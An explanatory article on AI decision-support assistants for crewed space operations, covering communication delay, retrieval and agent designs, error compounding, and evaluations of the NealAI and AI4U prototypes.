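# AI decision support in hazardous remote operations and how its outputs are checked

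## Why remote crews would consult an AI system, and how such systems work

A decision-support system is software that advises a person who keeps the authority to act. It may search a manual, suggest the cause of a fault or an illness, guide someone through a procedure or propose a route for a vehicle. Space agencies, universities and companies have recently begun to build such systems on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate an answer piece by piece. The intended operators, meaning the people who act on the advice, are astronauts, flight controllers, planners of Mars rover drives and pilots of underwater vehicles. Most of the systems are prototypes, and few have been used in a real operation.

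### Hazardous, and far from help

An operation is hazardous when a mistake can kill someone or destroy equipment. It is remote when expert help comes late or not at all and the crew has to manage with the spares, computers and data links it has. Remoteness therefore depends on more than distance. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, compared expeditions by communication delay, duration and evacuation time. People on an oil rig or on Everest can talk to experts at once and can expect supplies or rescue within hours or days. A submarine crew or an Antarctic party may wait much longer, but it is large and experienced and carries its own spares. A Mars crew of four to six people would have none of these advantages.

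Astronauts on the International Space Station (ISS) can return to Earth quickly. In January 2026 NASA cut an ISS mission short because one crew member had a medical problem, and the crew splashed down about 10.5 hours after undocking, according to Space.com's *SpaceX Crew-11 astronauts return to Earth after 1st-ever medical evacuation of ISS* (2026). A crew on the way to Mars could not get home that fast. In the talk *From Space to Street* (2025), NASA scientist Vera estimated that three or four weeks after departure the trip home would already take a year. No supply ship could reach the crew in transit either.

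Computing power is also scarce. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, give the physical reasons: in a vacuum no air carries heat away from a processor, the spacecraft's power supply limits how long the processor can run, and radiation can corrupt its memory or its results. By the time a slow computer produces an output, the observation it used is also old. Crews can't reach a distant data centre when the link is down, so some developers build assistants small enough to run on hardware the crew carries.

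### What a question costs

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 km per second, so the one-way delay is the distance divided by that speed. When Mars is near its closest, at 55 million km, the delay is 183 seconds, or about 3 minutes. At 400 million km it is 1,334 seconds, a little over 22 minutes. A question and its answer require two crossings, or four if the controllers have to ask something back before they can answer.

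| Distance from Earth | One way | Question and answer | With one query back from the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 384,000 km | 1.3 s | 2.6 s | 5.1 s |
| Mars, 55 million km | 3.1 min | 6.1 min | 12.2 min |
| Mars, 400 million km | 22.2 min | 44.5 min | 89 min |

These are minimum times, which exclude listening, thinking and any delay from the relay equipment. On lunar missions, the equipment adds more delay than the distance does. Parisi and colleagues expect round-trip signal times of 5 to 14 seconds on the coming Artemis flights because of delays in NASA's deep-space network.

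In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd made the same calculation for four possible trajectories for a crew leaving Earth in 2039. The one-way delay peaked at 21 to 22 minutes and stayed between 15 and 21 minutes while the crew was at Mars. They also looked at conjunction, which happens about every 26 months, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and distorts or blocks radio signals. Every mission they modelled lost contact once, for about two to three weeks. A relay spacecraft well to one side of the Sun could maintain contact, but it would add about five minutes to the delay each way.

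Ground control becomes less useful to a crew well before the communication delay reaches minutes. Parisi and colleagues reviewed Apollo and ISS incidents to estimate which tasks would have to move to the crew. On Apollo 16, controllers watching by video noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told his partner to secure them before they snagged. A round-trip delay of 5 to 10 seconds is already too long for that kind of intervention. At one to five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions alone, and at around ten minutes, the ground can no longer run the vehicle from moment to moment. These thresholds are informed guesses, because no crew has flown with a delay longer than three seconds. Even a fast voice link is not always enough, and the Apollo 14 crew could not find the rim of Cone Crater despite having one.

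In experiments, communication delay clearly slows people down, but it is less certain that it always makes their decisions worse. *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, by Mavrakis, Law and Shum, cites research on the ISS in which a 50-second delay was enough to worsen astronauts' performance, stress and mood. A review by Karasinski (2025) includes a laboratory study in which teams took significantly longer to repair failures under delay, though the teams without a delay may have been more prone to incorrect repairs.

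### The work that would move on board

Parisi and colleagues count more than 80 experts on the ground who, at any given moment, are watching data from the ISS, diagnosing faults, planning and overseeing the crew's work. Vera's talk divides this group into 22 console disciplines, backed by more than 30 engineers in a separate evaluation room. Controllers follow each procedure as the crew performs it and step in when a result looks wrong. They also track the vehicle's telemetry, the measurements that a vehicle, suit or robot sends about its own state.

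The hardest part of a controller's job is handling problems that the written procedures don't cover. Vera describes the procedures as "one failure deep", meaning that they cover single faults but not combinations of them. When the symptoms fit no procedure, controllers work out how long they have before the fault does harm and what the next worst failure would be. They also look for one cause that could explain several alarms, and for another reading that would confirm it.

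A 2013 failure on the ISS illustrates the workload. A pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut down automatically, and critical equipment was in danger of overheating. One controller restarted the loop while others decided what to switch off. Half an hour later the loop was still too cold, and engineers began reviewing manufacturing data that existed only on the ground. The repair took 12 days of round-the-clock work and ended with a spacewalk, or extravehicular activity (EVA), which is work in a spacesuit outside a vehicle or habitat.

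Parisi and colleagues reworked the first two hours of the failure on paper, keeping the real sequence of tasks but assuming a crew of four and a 20-minute communication delay each way. Two astronauts would have to restart the pump, one reading the steps and the other checking, while the other two sorted through about 30 alarms and chose which systems to shut down. The crew would also have to test the suspect valve themselves, because ground controllers would not risk sending commands to a ship whose current state they could not see.

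Vera counts an average of 1.7 vehicle incidents a year on the ISS that needed urgent diagnosis. NASA's *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025) puts the chance of at least one unforeseen failure in transit to Mars that could kill the crew or end the mission above 99%. That estimate applies the station's failure history to a ship that hasn't been built, so the exact figure deserves little weight, though a much lower one would still be alarming. In the same work, NASA's engineers modelled a crew member taking over the essential controllers' duties during a Mars spacewalk conducted at the pace of one on the ISS, and predicted an unacceptably high workload.

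Developers hope to fill this gap with software, some of which needs no language model. Conventional programs already detect readings outside their limits and trigger preset responses. But they cannot take a question in ordinary words, find the relevant pages among thousands, and connect them with the current readings.

### One alarm, followed through a system

In an invented case, an astronaut is repairing an antenna on the outside of a ship near Mars, in a suit like the one NASA uses on the ISS. A warning tone sounds in her headset, and the display on her chest shows a suit pressure of 4.1 pounds per square inch (psi), where about 4.3 is normal. She asks the ship's AI assistant whether she has to go back inside. The real suit has a backup pack with 30 minutes of oxygen (NASA, 2017). When Mars is at its farthest, an answer from Earth would take more than 44 minutes, so an astronaut already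 on the backup supply would run out of oxygen before it arrived.

First, software turns her speech into text and adds the suit's telemetry and perhaps a picture from her helmet camera. A multimodal model takes in images, sound or sensor data as well as text; one that links pictures with language is often called a vision-language model. An encoder typically converts the picture into the same kind of numerical representation that the model uses for words, and the model processes both together. Errors can already occur at this stage. Speech recognition may turn "four point one" into "four point nine". Glare can hide the digits on a gauge, and the model may misread the image without any sign of a problem. The real suit's pressure sensor is accurate only to within 0.15 psi, so a reading of 4.1 fits any true pressure from 3.95 to 4.25. The astronaut may have a slow leak, or a sensor that reads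 slightly low.

Next the assistant looks for guidance. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching relevant documents or data first and having the model answer from them. Bensch, Bensch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight*, describe the usual method. Before the flight, engineers split the manuals into passages, and a model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question comes in, the software converts it in the same way and picks the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

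similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the vector for the question and p is the vector for a passage, and a value near 1 means the two point in almost the same direction. The software then places the best-matching passages in the model's input, next to the question.

A close match may still be the wrong document. The crew runs a leak check on the suit before going out, and a passage about that check will score well against a question about falling pressure but be of little use to someone already outside. Bensch and colleagues point out that embeddings also handle numbers badly, because quite different values can end up at nearly the same point. A rule for one pressure limit may therefore look much like a rule for another. The right document may also be wholly or partly out of date. NASA's suit data book has revision V on its cover and pages marked M, N, P and U inside. This is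 normal for a reference book, but a program that retrieves single passages must identify which revision of each one still applies.

Plain RAG is also limited to what somebody indexed beforehand, so it cannot look up the suit's current pressure. The system needs tools for that, usually provided through an AI agent, which is a model that chooses and calls software tools over several steps to reach a goal. The model writes a request, such as one for the last ten minutes of pressure and oxygen readings. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. In the invented case, a well-designed agent would check how fast the astronaut is using oxygen. If gas is escaping, the regulator feeds in more to maintain the pressure, and consumption rises. Steady consumption would suggest a faulty sensor, though it would also fit a regulator that has stopped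 supplying enough.

An agent can call the wrong tool, mix up units, or ignore an error that a tool returns. The most deceptive failure at this step is relying on outdated data. The real suit usually alternates between sending its own data and biomedical data over the radio link to the ground, so the latest pressure reading on file may not match the current pressure. An agent that reasons correctly from a two-minute-old reading can therefore still reach a wrong conclusion about the suit.

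Some designs divide the work among several agents. METIS, a Mars assistant under development that Bensch and colleagues want to extend, has one agent to monitor telemetry, one to compare an anomaly with past cases, one to revise the mission plan and one to carry out the plan. The last agent goes beyond decision support because it acts. Wang and colleagues separate conversational advice from control for robots in space. The distinction matters for checking because a command, unlike advice, may take effect before a person can reject it.

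The LLM then writes its answer by estimating, from all the text so far, which piece of text is likely to come next, adding that piece and repeating the process. No step in this process checks the finished sentence against the suit, so the model can hallucinate, producing a fluent statement that is false or that the sources do not support. In an example from Bensch and colleagues, an astronaut on a spacewalk asks how to fix a component that the model's training data did not cover. The model gives plausible steps that use an unsuitable tool, worded as confidently as a correct answer. Retrieved pages make hallucination less likely, but the model can still misquote a page or combine two procedures that do not belong together.

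An astronaut can misunderstand even a correct answer. Suppose the assistant correctly tells her that she may continue unless the pressure in this invented suit falls below 4.0, and she takes in only that she may continue. Mission Control guards against this by having the crew repeat instructions. During the Apollo 13 emergency, an astronaut read back the start-up steps for the lunar module one at a time, and the controller confirmed each one. A chat assistant does not include this check unless its designers add it.

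### Checking a system and checking an answer

People accept plausible wrong explanations from each other too. In July 2013 the astronaut Luca Parmitano came back from a spacewalk with almost half a litre of water in his helmet. The team assumed that his drink bag had leaked and replaced it. A week later he went out again, and water from a fault in the suit's cooling system crept over his face. Hansen (2019), in *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned*, gives the total as almost 1.4 litres and lists the earlier misdiagnosis among the causes. CBS News' *NASA vows to correct problems that led to dangerous EVA leak* quotes the investigators' conclusion that nobody in the spacewalk community had challenged the drink-bag explanation. According to a NASA account, his partner Chris Cassidy tested that explanation during the second spacewalk by telling Parmitano to drink the bag dry, and the water kept rising.

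Cassidy's test checked one answer in the situation where it mattered. To check a whole system, engineers verify before deployment that it meets its stated requirements, for instance that every answer cites a procedure in force. They also need to validate that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it, such as with thick gloves on and an alarm sounding. Wang and colleagues describe validation for space robots as a path from simulation through ground tests to space, with data from each stage feeding back into the one before.

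An assistant that answers 98 of 100 test questions correctly may still get the next one wrong, and the score cannot be used to tell which answers are wrong. Verification in a second, narrower sense therefore means checking a single answer before anyone uses it. That check has to work without an answer key and in the time the emergency allows. One well-checked answer is also poor evidence that later answers will be correct. Engineers have to repeat at least part of their tests when the model or the manuals are updated.

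The main checks serve one or both of these purposes. Source links show the operator which passages the answer rests on, so she can compare the two if she has a free hand and time to read. Rule checks compare a proposed action with fixed limits. Simulation checks simulate the action before anyone carries it out, sometimes on a digital twin, a software replica of a particular machine. RASAGE, which its developers present on UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations*, combines these methods. It retrieves flight rules that the user can trace, and it uses fixed models of the astronaut's body, the surroundings and the vehicle to test whether a plan is feasible. A simulation relies on the state that somebody enters, so this check can also miss an outdated reading.

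In expert scoring, specialists grade a sample of answers. This catches errors that no rule covers, but specialists are scarce and grading takes up their time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that lets developers compare models or versions; UC Davis has built one for spacewalks with more than 600 tasks. In shadow mode, a system runs on live data while engineers record its advice without letting it affect the operation, and later compare it with what the controllers did. This comes closest to real use, but emergencies are rare. The station averages 1.7 urgent diagnoses a year, so a year in shadow mode would yield one or two of the cases that matter most.

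Human review leaves the decision with a person who reads the advice and can reject it. This check is weaker than it sounds because people tend to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. On a spacewalk near Mars, the only reviewer who can answer in time may be the astronaut whose suit pressure is falling, or a crewmate inside the ship who is already doing several controllers' jobs.

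## NealAI: answering an astronaut's questions about robots

In July 2025 an astronaut on the ISS typed questions to NealAI, a prototype assistant by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the European Space Agency (ESA), as part of an experiment in which he commanded four robots in Germany. In their December 2025 conference paper, *NealAI*, Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues report error rates for the assistant's separate steps as well as its finished answers, so readers can see where many of the wrong answers came from.

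### The robots and the session

The experiment was part of Surface Avatar, a series that ran from 2022 to 2025. Astronauts on the station directed robots in an artificial Martian landscape at DLR's site in Oberpfaffenhofen. The aim was for one person with little training to manage a team of different robots. In the last session, on 24 July 2025, NASA astronaut Jonny Kim had four robots to direct: Rollin' Justin, a humanoid; Interact, a rover with an arm; and two four-legged robots, the large Spot and the small Bert.

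ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* describes two tasks. In the first, Spot searched the terrain for sample containers and brought them to a handover station, where Justin picked them up and took them to a lander. In the second, Interact carried Bert to a cave, and Kim used the rover's arm to clear a boulder from the entrance. The team had deliberately jammed one of Bert's legs, so Kim had the robot try different gaits until it could walk on three. According to DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025), Kim finished every task, including the optional ones, in two and a half hours.

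Kim could steer a robot with a joystick and a force-feedback device, or choose a command and let the robot carry it out. The available commands kept changing. The robot Justin, for example, could not pick up a container until it had located the handover station and driven there. Astronauts train for these sessions, but Knestel and colleagues expected them to forget some instructions or lose track of what the robots were doing.

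NealAI ran on the ground, next to the robots, on a computer with two 48 GB graphics processors. Only the chat panel was on the station. The model was Mistral Small 3.2, which has about 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest openly available model that the team names for comparison has a trillion. The team chose a small model because future spacecraft will have little computing power, and ran it locally because of strict privacy requirements. The session did not test whether such a model could run on a spacecraft. Developers of document assistants meant to work without a link to Earth have worked on that problem.

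### From question to answer

When Kim typed a question, the software first noted which robot he had selected on the screen. It then gave the LLM a fixed description of that robot, a list of the actions the robot could carry out at that moment, and a summary of the mission. With these in front of it, the LLM sorted the question into one of five classes:

- specific robot actions, such as picking up a container
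- teleoperation, meaning how to steer the selected robot by hand
- the screen interface
- the mission protocol, which sets out the day's goals
- general questions about the robots, the mission or the situation.

The question's class determined what the software fetched next. For three of the classes, it fetched a static text: a description of the screen and the position of its parts, steering instructions for the selected robot, or a summary of the day's goals. For a general question, it fetched nothing more.

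Questions about actions were harder to answer because the answer depended on what the robot had already done. The LLM compared the question with a list of all the robot's actions and picked the one that seemed to match. If the robot could carry it out at once, the software returned a sentence saying so. If the action was blocked, the software had to find the reason. A lookup table was enough for Spot and Interact, since a block usually had one main cause. For instance, Spot cannot move to the handover station while it is still in its charging dock.

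Justin's actions depend on each other in longer sequences, so the team used a symbolic planner for this robot. The planner is a conventional program that stores the conditions each action requires and the changes it causes. It searches for a series of actions that leads from the robot's present state to the one the operator wants. If a pick-up command is blocked, the plan might be to locate the handover station and then drive to it, which makes the pick-up available. The planner set the order of the steps, and the LLM only had to put them into sentences. The LLM could still garble a step, and the plan could be wrong if the robot had a false record of where things were.

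In the last step, the LLM received the question and the fetched text. The team also repeated the robot's description and list of actions, in case the software had fetched the wrong text. A further call to the model then checked whether the answer stayed within the scope of the mission. Inference took an average of 4.5 seconds.

This is retrieval-augmented generation, but the LLM chooses the source itself instead of relying on the embeddings described earlier. The same group had used embeddings in RACCOON, a question-answering system for a wheelchair with a robot arm. In *Grounding Embodied Question-Answering with State Summaries from Existing Robot Modules*, Bustamante, Knauer and colleagues trained a classifier on 322 labelled example questions, and the sources it picked included the correct one 93.5% of the time. The team dropped this method for NealAI because somebody would have had to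 write and label examples for every type of question the system might receive.

### How often the model chose the right source

Knestel and colleagues tested the sorting on digital twins of the four robots in four scenarios. In one, Justin had no estimate of its own position and Spot stood in its dock, and in another, Bert could not walk. Project members wrote most of the 161 test questions, and the rest were Kim's questions from the live session. ChatGPT then rephrased them to produce a larger set of 309 questions about specific actions and 110 that were not.

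The team put each of the 110 non-action questions to NealAI twice for every combination of robot and scenario, 3,520 times in all. They excluded 89 attempts that the scope check wrongly blocked, and NealAI classified 84% of the remaining 3,431 correctly. Counting the 89 as failures would be fairer, because an astronaut whose question is blocked gets no answer, and it would lower the figure to about 82%. The LLM mostly misclassified questions as general, a class for which the software fetches nothing.

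On 2,434 questions about robot actions, the LLM chose the right class 74% of the time. When it did, it matched the question to the right action 78% of the time, so both steps succeeded for only 57.7% of the questions.

The same questions gave worse results when Justin or Interact was selected than when Bert or Spot was. The team suspected that the extra text about the selected robot was the cause, so they reran the tests without the robot's description and list of actions in the sorting prompt.

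| Class of question | Sorted correctly with the added text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| General | 82% | 93% |
| Teleoperation | 71% | 90% |
| Mission protocol | 89% | 97% |
| Screen interface | 74% | 92% |
| Specific robot actions | 74% | 48% |

Including a list of actions in the prompt seems to incline the model to treat questions as being about actions, which helps with those questions but hurts with others. Knestel and colleagues conclude that leaving the list out is better because overall accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. But that matches the rise in the unweighted average of the five question classes, from 78% to 84%. Questions about actions made up 82 of the 161 original questions, and when the classes are weighted by their share of that set, accuracy falls from about 77% to 70%. The better prompt therefore depends on what astronauts will ask, which is not yet known.

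### How errors multiply along a chain

The 57.7% is a product of two success rates. If every step in a chain needs the one before it, the probability that all of them succeed is

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the success rate of the first step and each later p is the success rate of that step when all the earlier ones have succeeded. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies this rule to questions that take several steps of reasoning. Out of 100 action questions, NealAI sorted 74 correctly and found the right action for 78% of those 74, which leaves about 58.

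Longer chains of steps are much less reliable, even when each step is usually right. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives an example in which ten items, each with a 90% chance of being right, have only about a 35% chance of all being right. That calculation multiplies the same rate for every item, which assumes that errors are independent, but LLM errors often aren't. A model that misreads a condition early on tends to get everything that depends on it wrong, while a correct early step can make later ones easy. The true figure can therefore be higher or lower than the product. NealAI's 57.7% does not have this problem, because the team measured the second rate only on questions the model had already sorted correctly.

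Mistakes in the first step seem to be especially hard to recover from. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traces the vast majority of unrecoverable failures in chains of models to a flawed initial plan. The error rate depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, introduced an error in 11% of its plans on one benchmark and in 40% on another.

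Checks between the stages of a chain can also remove more errors than a check at the end. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports experiments in which several models processed a text in sequence and GPT-4o looked for false claims in it. GPT-4o detected 72% of them after the first stage but only 51% after the fourth, because the later stages had removed the details needed to recognise the error. Without any check, 60.7% of the false claims remained at the end. A check at the end lowered this to 58.4%, and checks between the stages lowered it to 16.2%. Newer models would probably give different percentages, but they cannot recover details that are no longer in the text either.

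NealAI's only check comes at the end, and it tests whether the answer is on topic, not whether it is true. NealAI doesn't check how it has classified a question before fetching information, so a wrong class goes uncorrected. The system could show the astronaut which action the model has matched and let her correct it before the planner runs. However, NealAI loses less information between steps than the chains in these experiments, because its last step still has the original question and the list of actions.

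### Right answers from the wrong source

The sorting rates therefore do not measure how often the final answer was correct. To measure that, the team collected 387 answers to the original questions, and one author judged them. An answer counted as correct if it contained true information relevant to the question and no hallucinations. By this standard, 76% were correct.

Having the right source made a correct answer much more likely but did not guarantee one. The reported figures imply that the model sorted about a quarter of the questions wrongly, and that roughly one in seven answers was wrong even when it had the right text. Of the wrongly sorted questions, 43% still received a correct answer, because the last prompt always included the robot's description and its available and blocked actions. The LLM could therefore answer questions about whether Justin was able to pick up a container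 even if the software had fetched nothing on the subject. It correctly answered 79% of the wrongly sorted questions about actions.

The safety net contained nothing about the screen. Only the interface description covered it, and the software fetched that description only for questions classed as interface questions. When the LLM misclassified an interface question, it had to answer without that information, and just 5% of those answers were correct. Correct answers to teleoperation and mission protocol questions also depended strongly on fetching the right source. In the team's preliminary tests, answers had got worse as the prompt got longer, so enlarging the safety net might not have helped. Bustamante and colleagues had similarly found that giving RACCOON's model all ten sources at once made its answers slower and less accurate, although they suspected that the prompt and their compressed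 model were partly responsible.

The 79% for actions may also overstate the system's performance. An astronaut who asks how to pick up a container wants to know what to do first. If the system correctly answers that the action is blocked but leaves out the planner's instructions, the answer might be judged true and relevant even though it doesn't tell her how to proceed.

The grades are better evidence of differences between kinds of answer than of NealAI's overall accuracy. The grader saw only the question and the answer, not which source NealAI had used, so personal bias is unlikely to explain the gap between answers from right and wrong sources. The 5% for interface questions is also believable as a sign of where the design is weak. The overall 76% is less secure because it rests on the judgement of one person who had helped build the system, with no second grader to show how often another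 expert would disagree. Most of the questions also came from people who knew what NealAI could answer. Bustamante and colleagues had a co-author grade RACCOON's answers too, and warned that the results "may be biased". NealAI's score also treats all errors alike, whether an answer gets a trivial fact wrong or sends a robot the wrong way.

### The scope filter and its cost

Developers use scope filters to keep an assistant to the subject it was built for and has sources on. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) defines an off-topic prompt as one irrelevant to the domain or scope set in the system's instructions. It proposes having an LLM generate many pairs of instructions and questions, some on topic and some off, and training a classifier to tell them apart. NealAI's filter needs no training. It gives the LLM the finished answer and a description of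 the mission, but not the astronaut's question, and the LLM judges whether the answer falls within the mission's scope.

The filter kept NealAI on topic, but it also blocked some useful exchanges. In the sorting tests it blocked 127 legitimate questions out of 5,992, or about 2%. During the session Kim tried some arithmetic, and the filter removed the answers. He was only testing the system, but an astronaut on a real mission might well need a quick calculation, such as how long a rover will take to return. Short follow-up questions can also cause problems, because they depend on what came before and NealAI kept no record of the conversation. The team had switched this off to keep the prompts short.

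The filter also gives no protection against false statements about the robots. These are on topic, so they pass.

### What the astronaut asked

Kim began his session with NealAI by asking, in his own words, five questions the team had chosen. They covered the mission protocol, what the robots could do, which of Justin's actions were blocked, how to unblock them, and what NealAI could help with. All five matched the sources the team had prepared, and NealAI answered them accurately.

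Kim then had a few minutes to ask whatever he liked, with mixed results. Asked which robots resembled dogs, NealAI correctly named Bert and Spot. Asked which robot was the fastest, it wrongly named Bert. When Kim followed up with "And how fast is that?", the filter blocked the question as off topic. When he asked how to realign the overlays on his screen, the LLM misclassified this interface question and invented an answer, as expected from the tests on the digital twins.

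On other questions, such as which robot had the most cameras and how fast Bert could move, NealAI correctly replied that it did not have the information. Without a figure for Bert's speed, it had no basis for claiming that Bert was the fastest. It acknowledged that the figure was missing when asked for it directly, but still made a comparison that depended on it. An astronaut reading the two answers separately would have had no reason to trust one less than the other.

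Afterwards Kim rated the assistant on a scale from 0 to 6. He gave it 5 for general information, 4 each for the interface and the robots, and 3 each for information about the mission and for how much it knew about the mission. These ratings measure his impression of the assistant, not its accuracy. He gave the interface a 4 even though the assistant had invented its answer about the overlays, and the questionnaire does not show whether he had noticed.

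The two published accounts of the session differ on how Kim used NealAI. Knestel and colleagues write that he questioned it while operating the robots. DLR's announcement also says it supported him in real time, but says he asked his questions about the robots and the interface during preparation and training. DLR also says its developers trained the chatbot for the mission, whereas the paper describes an existing model with specially written prompts and functions. Neither account mentions Kim acting on an answer. His success with the tasks is therefore no evidence that NealAI helped, and there was no comparison with an astronaut working without it.

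A test with one astronaut can show that the system works over a real link to the station. It can also expose failures that the developers did not plan for, which is why the contrast between the five prepared questions and the free ones is useful. But one user is too few to estimate an error rate or to show whether other astronauts would ask similar questions, and Knestel and colleagues call for a study with more users. The stakes were also low, since the robots were on Earth with their engineers close by.

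Some of the same researchers have since tried to help the operator without waiting for a question. *Toward Improving Task-Level Commanding in Space Robotics Teleoperation Through Shared Mental Models* (Mayershofer, Lay and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bayesian method that estimates the operator's goal from their inputs, the robot's state and how people usually do the task, then recommends the next command. The method revises the probability of each possible goal as new evidence comes in. The researchers tested it on data from Surface Avatar by comparing its recommendations with the commands the astronauts chose and those an expert would have chosen. An astronaut's choice is not always the best one, but comparing against it does not require a developer to grade the system's answers.

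## Document assistants that run without a link to Earth

NealAI ran on the ground, so a radio failure would have cut the astronaut off from both the assistant and the controllers. A crew that wants answers from its manuals during a blackout needs the model, the documents and the search software on its own computer. Bensch and colleagues point out that CIMON, an earlier talking assistant on the ISS, gave predefined responses and depended on a constant connection.

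### Fitting a model on board

A language model's parameters have to stay in memory while it runs. The space they take up is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 24 billion parameters, the size of NealAI's, needs 48 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, a common format. At 4 bits it needs 12 GB and fits on one desktop graphics card. This compression, called quantisation, divides the parameters by a scale factor and rounds each result to a whole number. Four bits allow only 16 different whole numbers, so 0.31 and 0.34 may be stored as the same one. Each rounding error is small, but there are billions of them, so developers have to test the compressed model again rather than assume it is as accurate as the original.

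Designers can also choose a model with fewer parameters, which usually holds less knowledge. Li and Whittle, in *Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning*, accept this limitation for their spacewalk planner and use retrieval to supply details that the small model lacks or that have changed since its training.

Power and heat set further limits. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* reports that while a small model was answering on a spacecraft-type processor with 8 GB of memory, the processor's power consumption rose from about 4 to 11 watts and its temperature by 3 to 5°C. In ground tests, the model produced 19 tokens (pieces of text) per second, so an answer of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, would take more than ten seconds. These figures come from a vendor and don't cover accuracy. Models already in orbit are also small by current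 standards. Two models with 8 billion parameters, which analyse satellite images and astronomical data, are among the largest, according to People's Daily's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026).

Radiation can flip single bits in memory. A flipped bit in one of a model's billions of parameters may make no visible difference, but one in a stored manual could be dangerous. The characters "4" and "5" differ by a single bit in standard text encoding, so one flip could turn a pressure limit of 4.0 into 5.0. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, and software can find damaged files by comparing them with stored checksums. The ISS computer that has run language models is built from ordinary commercial servers, according to ISS National Lab (2024). Earth's magnetic field shields the station from much of the radiation that a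 ship on the way to Mars would meet, so good performance on the ISS doesn't prove the same hardware would last the trip.

An onboard library is also only as current as its last upload. When engineers on Earth revise a procedure, they have to send the new text, and the onboard software has to index it and withdraw the old version. No revision can arrive during the weeks around conjunction. Updating a manual is still much easier than replacing the model. At an assumed one megabit per second, a 100-kilobyte procedure would take less than a second to transmit, while 12 GB of model parameters would take almost 27 hours. Bensch and colleagues suggest carrying backup assistants with archived data, but a backup with an old archive would bring back old procedures when it took over.

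### AI4U at the French space agency

CNES, the French space agency, has built an assistant called AI4U that runs entirely on local hardware, though so far only on Earth. Baron, Marche and colleagues (2025) describe its design and first trials in *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations*. The assistant, now called AMAIA, is part of a programme to test technology for bases on the Moon and Mars. It accepts typed or spoken requests in French or English, searches documents and reads sensors. It also switches equipment on and off, which goes beyond decision support.

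OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper first turns spoken requests into text. A small, fast classifier called Tock then compares the text with a list of common requests, such as reading a temperature or turning on a light. If its confidence exceeds a set threshold, Tock handles the request itself. For example, it extracts the device and the location from "Turn on the light in the greenhouse" and sends the command.

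Everything else goes to an LLM agent, a quantised Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. It calls its tools one at a time in a loop called ReAct ("reasoning and acting"). If an astronaut asks for a summary of last week's maintenance on the water recycler and asks whether its efficiency is normal, the agent has to search the maintenance log, read the current telemetry, find the normal range in the manual and compare the two. As in NealAI's chain, a mistake at one step can make all the later ones wrong.

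Baron and colleagues expect the classifier to be more robust than the LLM on common commands because it always treats the same input in the same way. However, it would also repeat its mistakes. For example, "Can I turn off the water pump?" closely resembles "Turn off the water pump". If Tock classified the question as the command with enough confidence, it would stop the pump without passing the question to the LLM. A higher confidence threshold would make this less likely but would send more requests to the slower LLM.

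The AI4U agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description, and a specification of the data it takes and returns. The LLM chooses a tool from these descriptions, so developers can add one without retraining the model, but a vague description may lead to the wrong choice. The tools connect the agent to a simulated habitat, a rover, the crew's smartwatches and a scheduler. The scheduler can run a command after a delay, such as switching off a fan 20 minutes later, but the reason for the command may no longer apply by then.

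AI4U answers questions from documents by searching a vector database of manuals and procedures, as in ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. It can also consult a store of linked facts about space equipment. Baron and colleagues describe a similar store of past conversations, so that an astronaut could ask what the crew had discussed the day before. But they write in their plans for future work that the system still handles most questions without memory of earlier ones. They also plan to add step-by-step guidance through procedures.

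Their measurements concern response time:

| Request | Classifier | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sensor or switch a device | about 0.2 s | about 5 s |
| Look up a procedure | – | 6–8 s |
| Carry out a task in several steps | – | 8–12 s |

The classifier's 0.2 seconds is too short to include speech processing, which takes 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so a spoken command probably takes 0.7 to 1.7 seconds. Typical spoken movement commands reached the rover in less than five seconds. That is quick enough for "move forward two metres" but slow for "stop", because a rover travelling at half a metre per second could cover up to 2.5 metres before the command arrived.

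Six people used AI4U's text chat for a month at the Mars Desert Research Station, where crews simulate life on Mars. They could contact mission support only during a short daily window, but the assistant was always available. Afterwards they praised it as clear, responsive and easy to use, and the developers fixed several bugs that the stay exposed. This is good evidence that a crew can use the system without an internet connection, but Baron and colleagues leave accuracy and task success to a later evaluation. They noticed that answers were more factual when the system used retrieval than when it relied on the model's own knowledge, though they give no figures.

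The evidence from professional operators is thinner. The paper's abstract mentions an evaluation of the operational concept with operators from CADMOS, the CNES centre that supports microgravity experiments and space operations, but the body of the paper describes only workshops in which CADMOS staff and scientists helped define the requirements. The workshops could show what operators want from an assistant, but not whether they could rely on this one.

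The prototype also needs far more power than a spacecraft is likely to have available for computing. It runs on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card that draws up to 450 watts, about 40 times as much as the processor in the Satlyt tests. The team plans to move AI4U to small computers such as Nvidia's Jetson Xavier. That will require more compression, and the response times in the table will no longer apply.

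### Following references between documents

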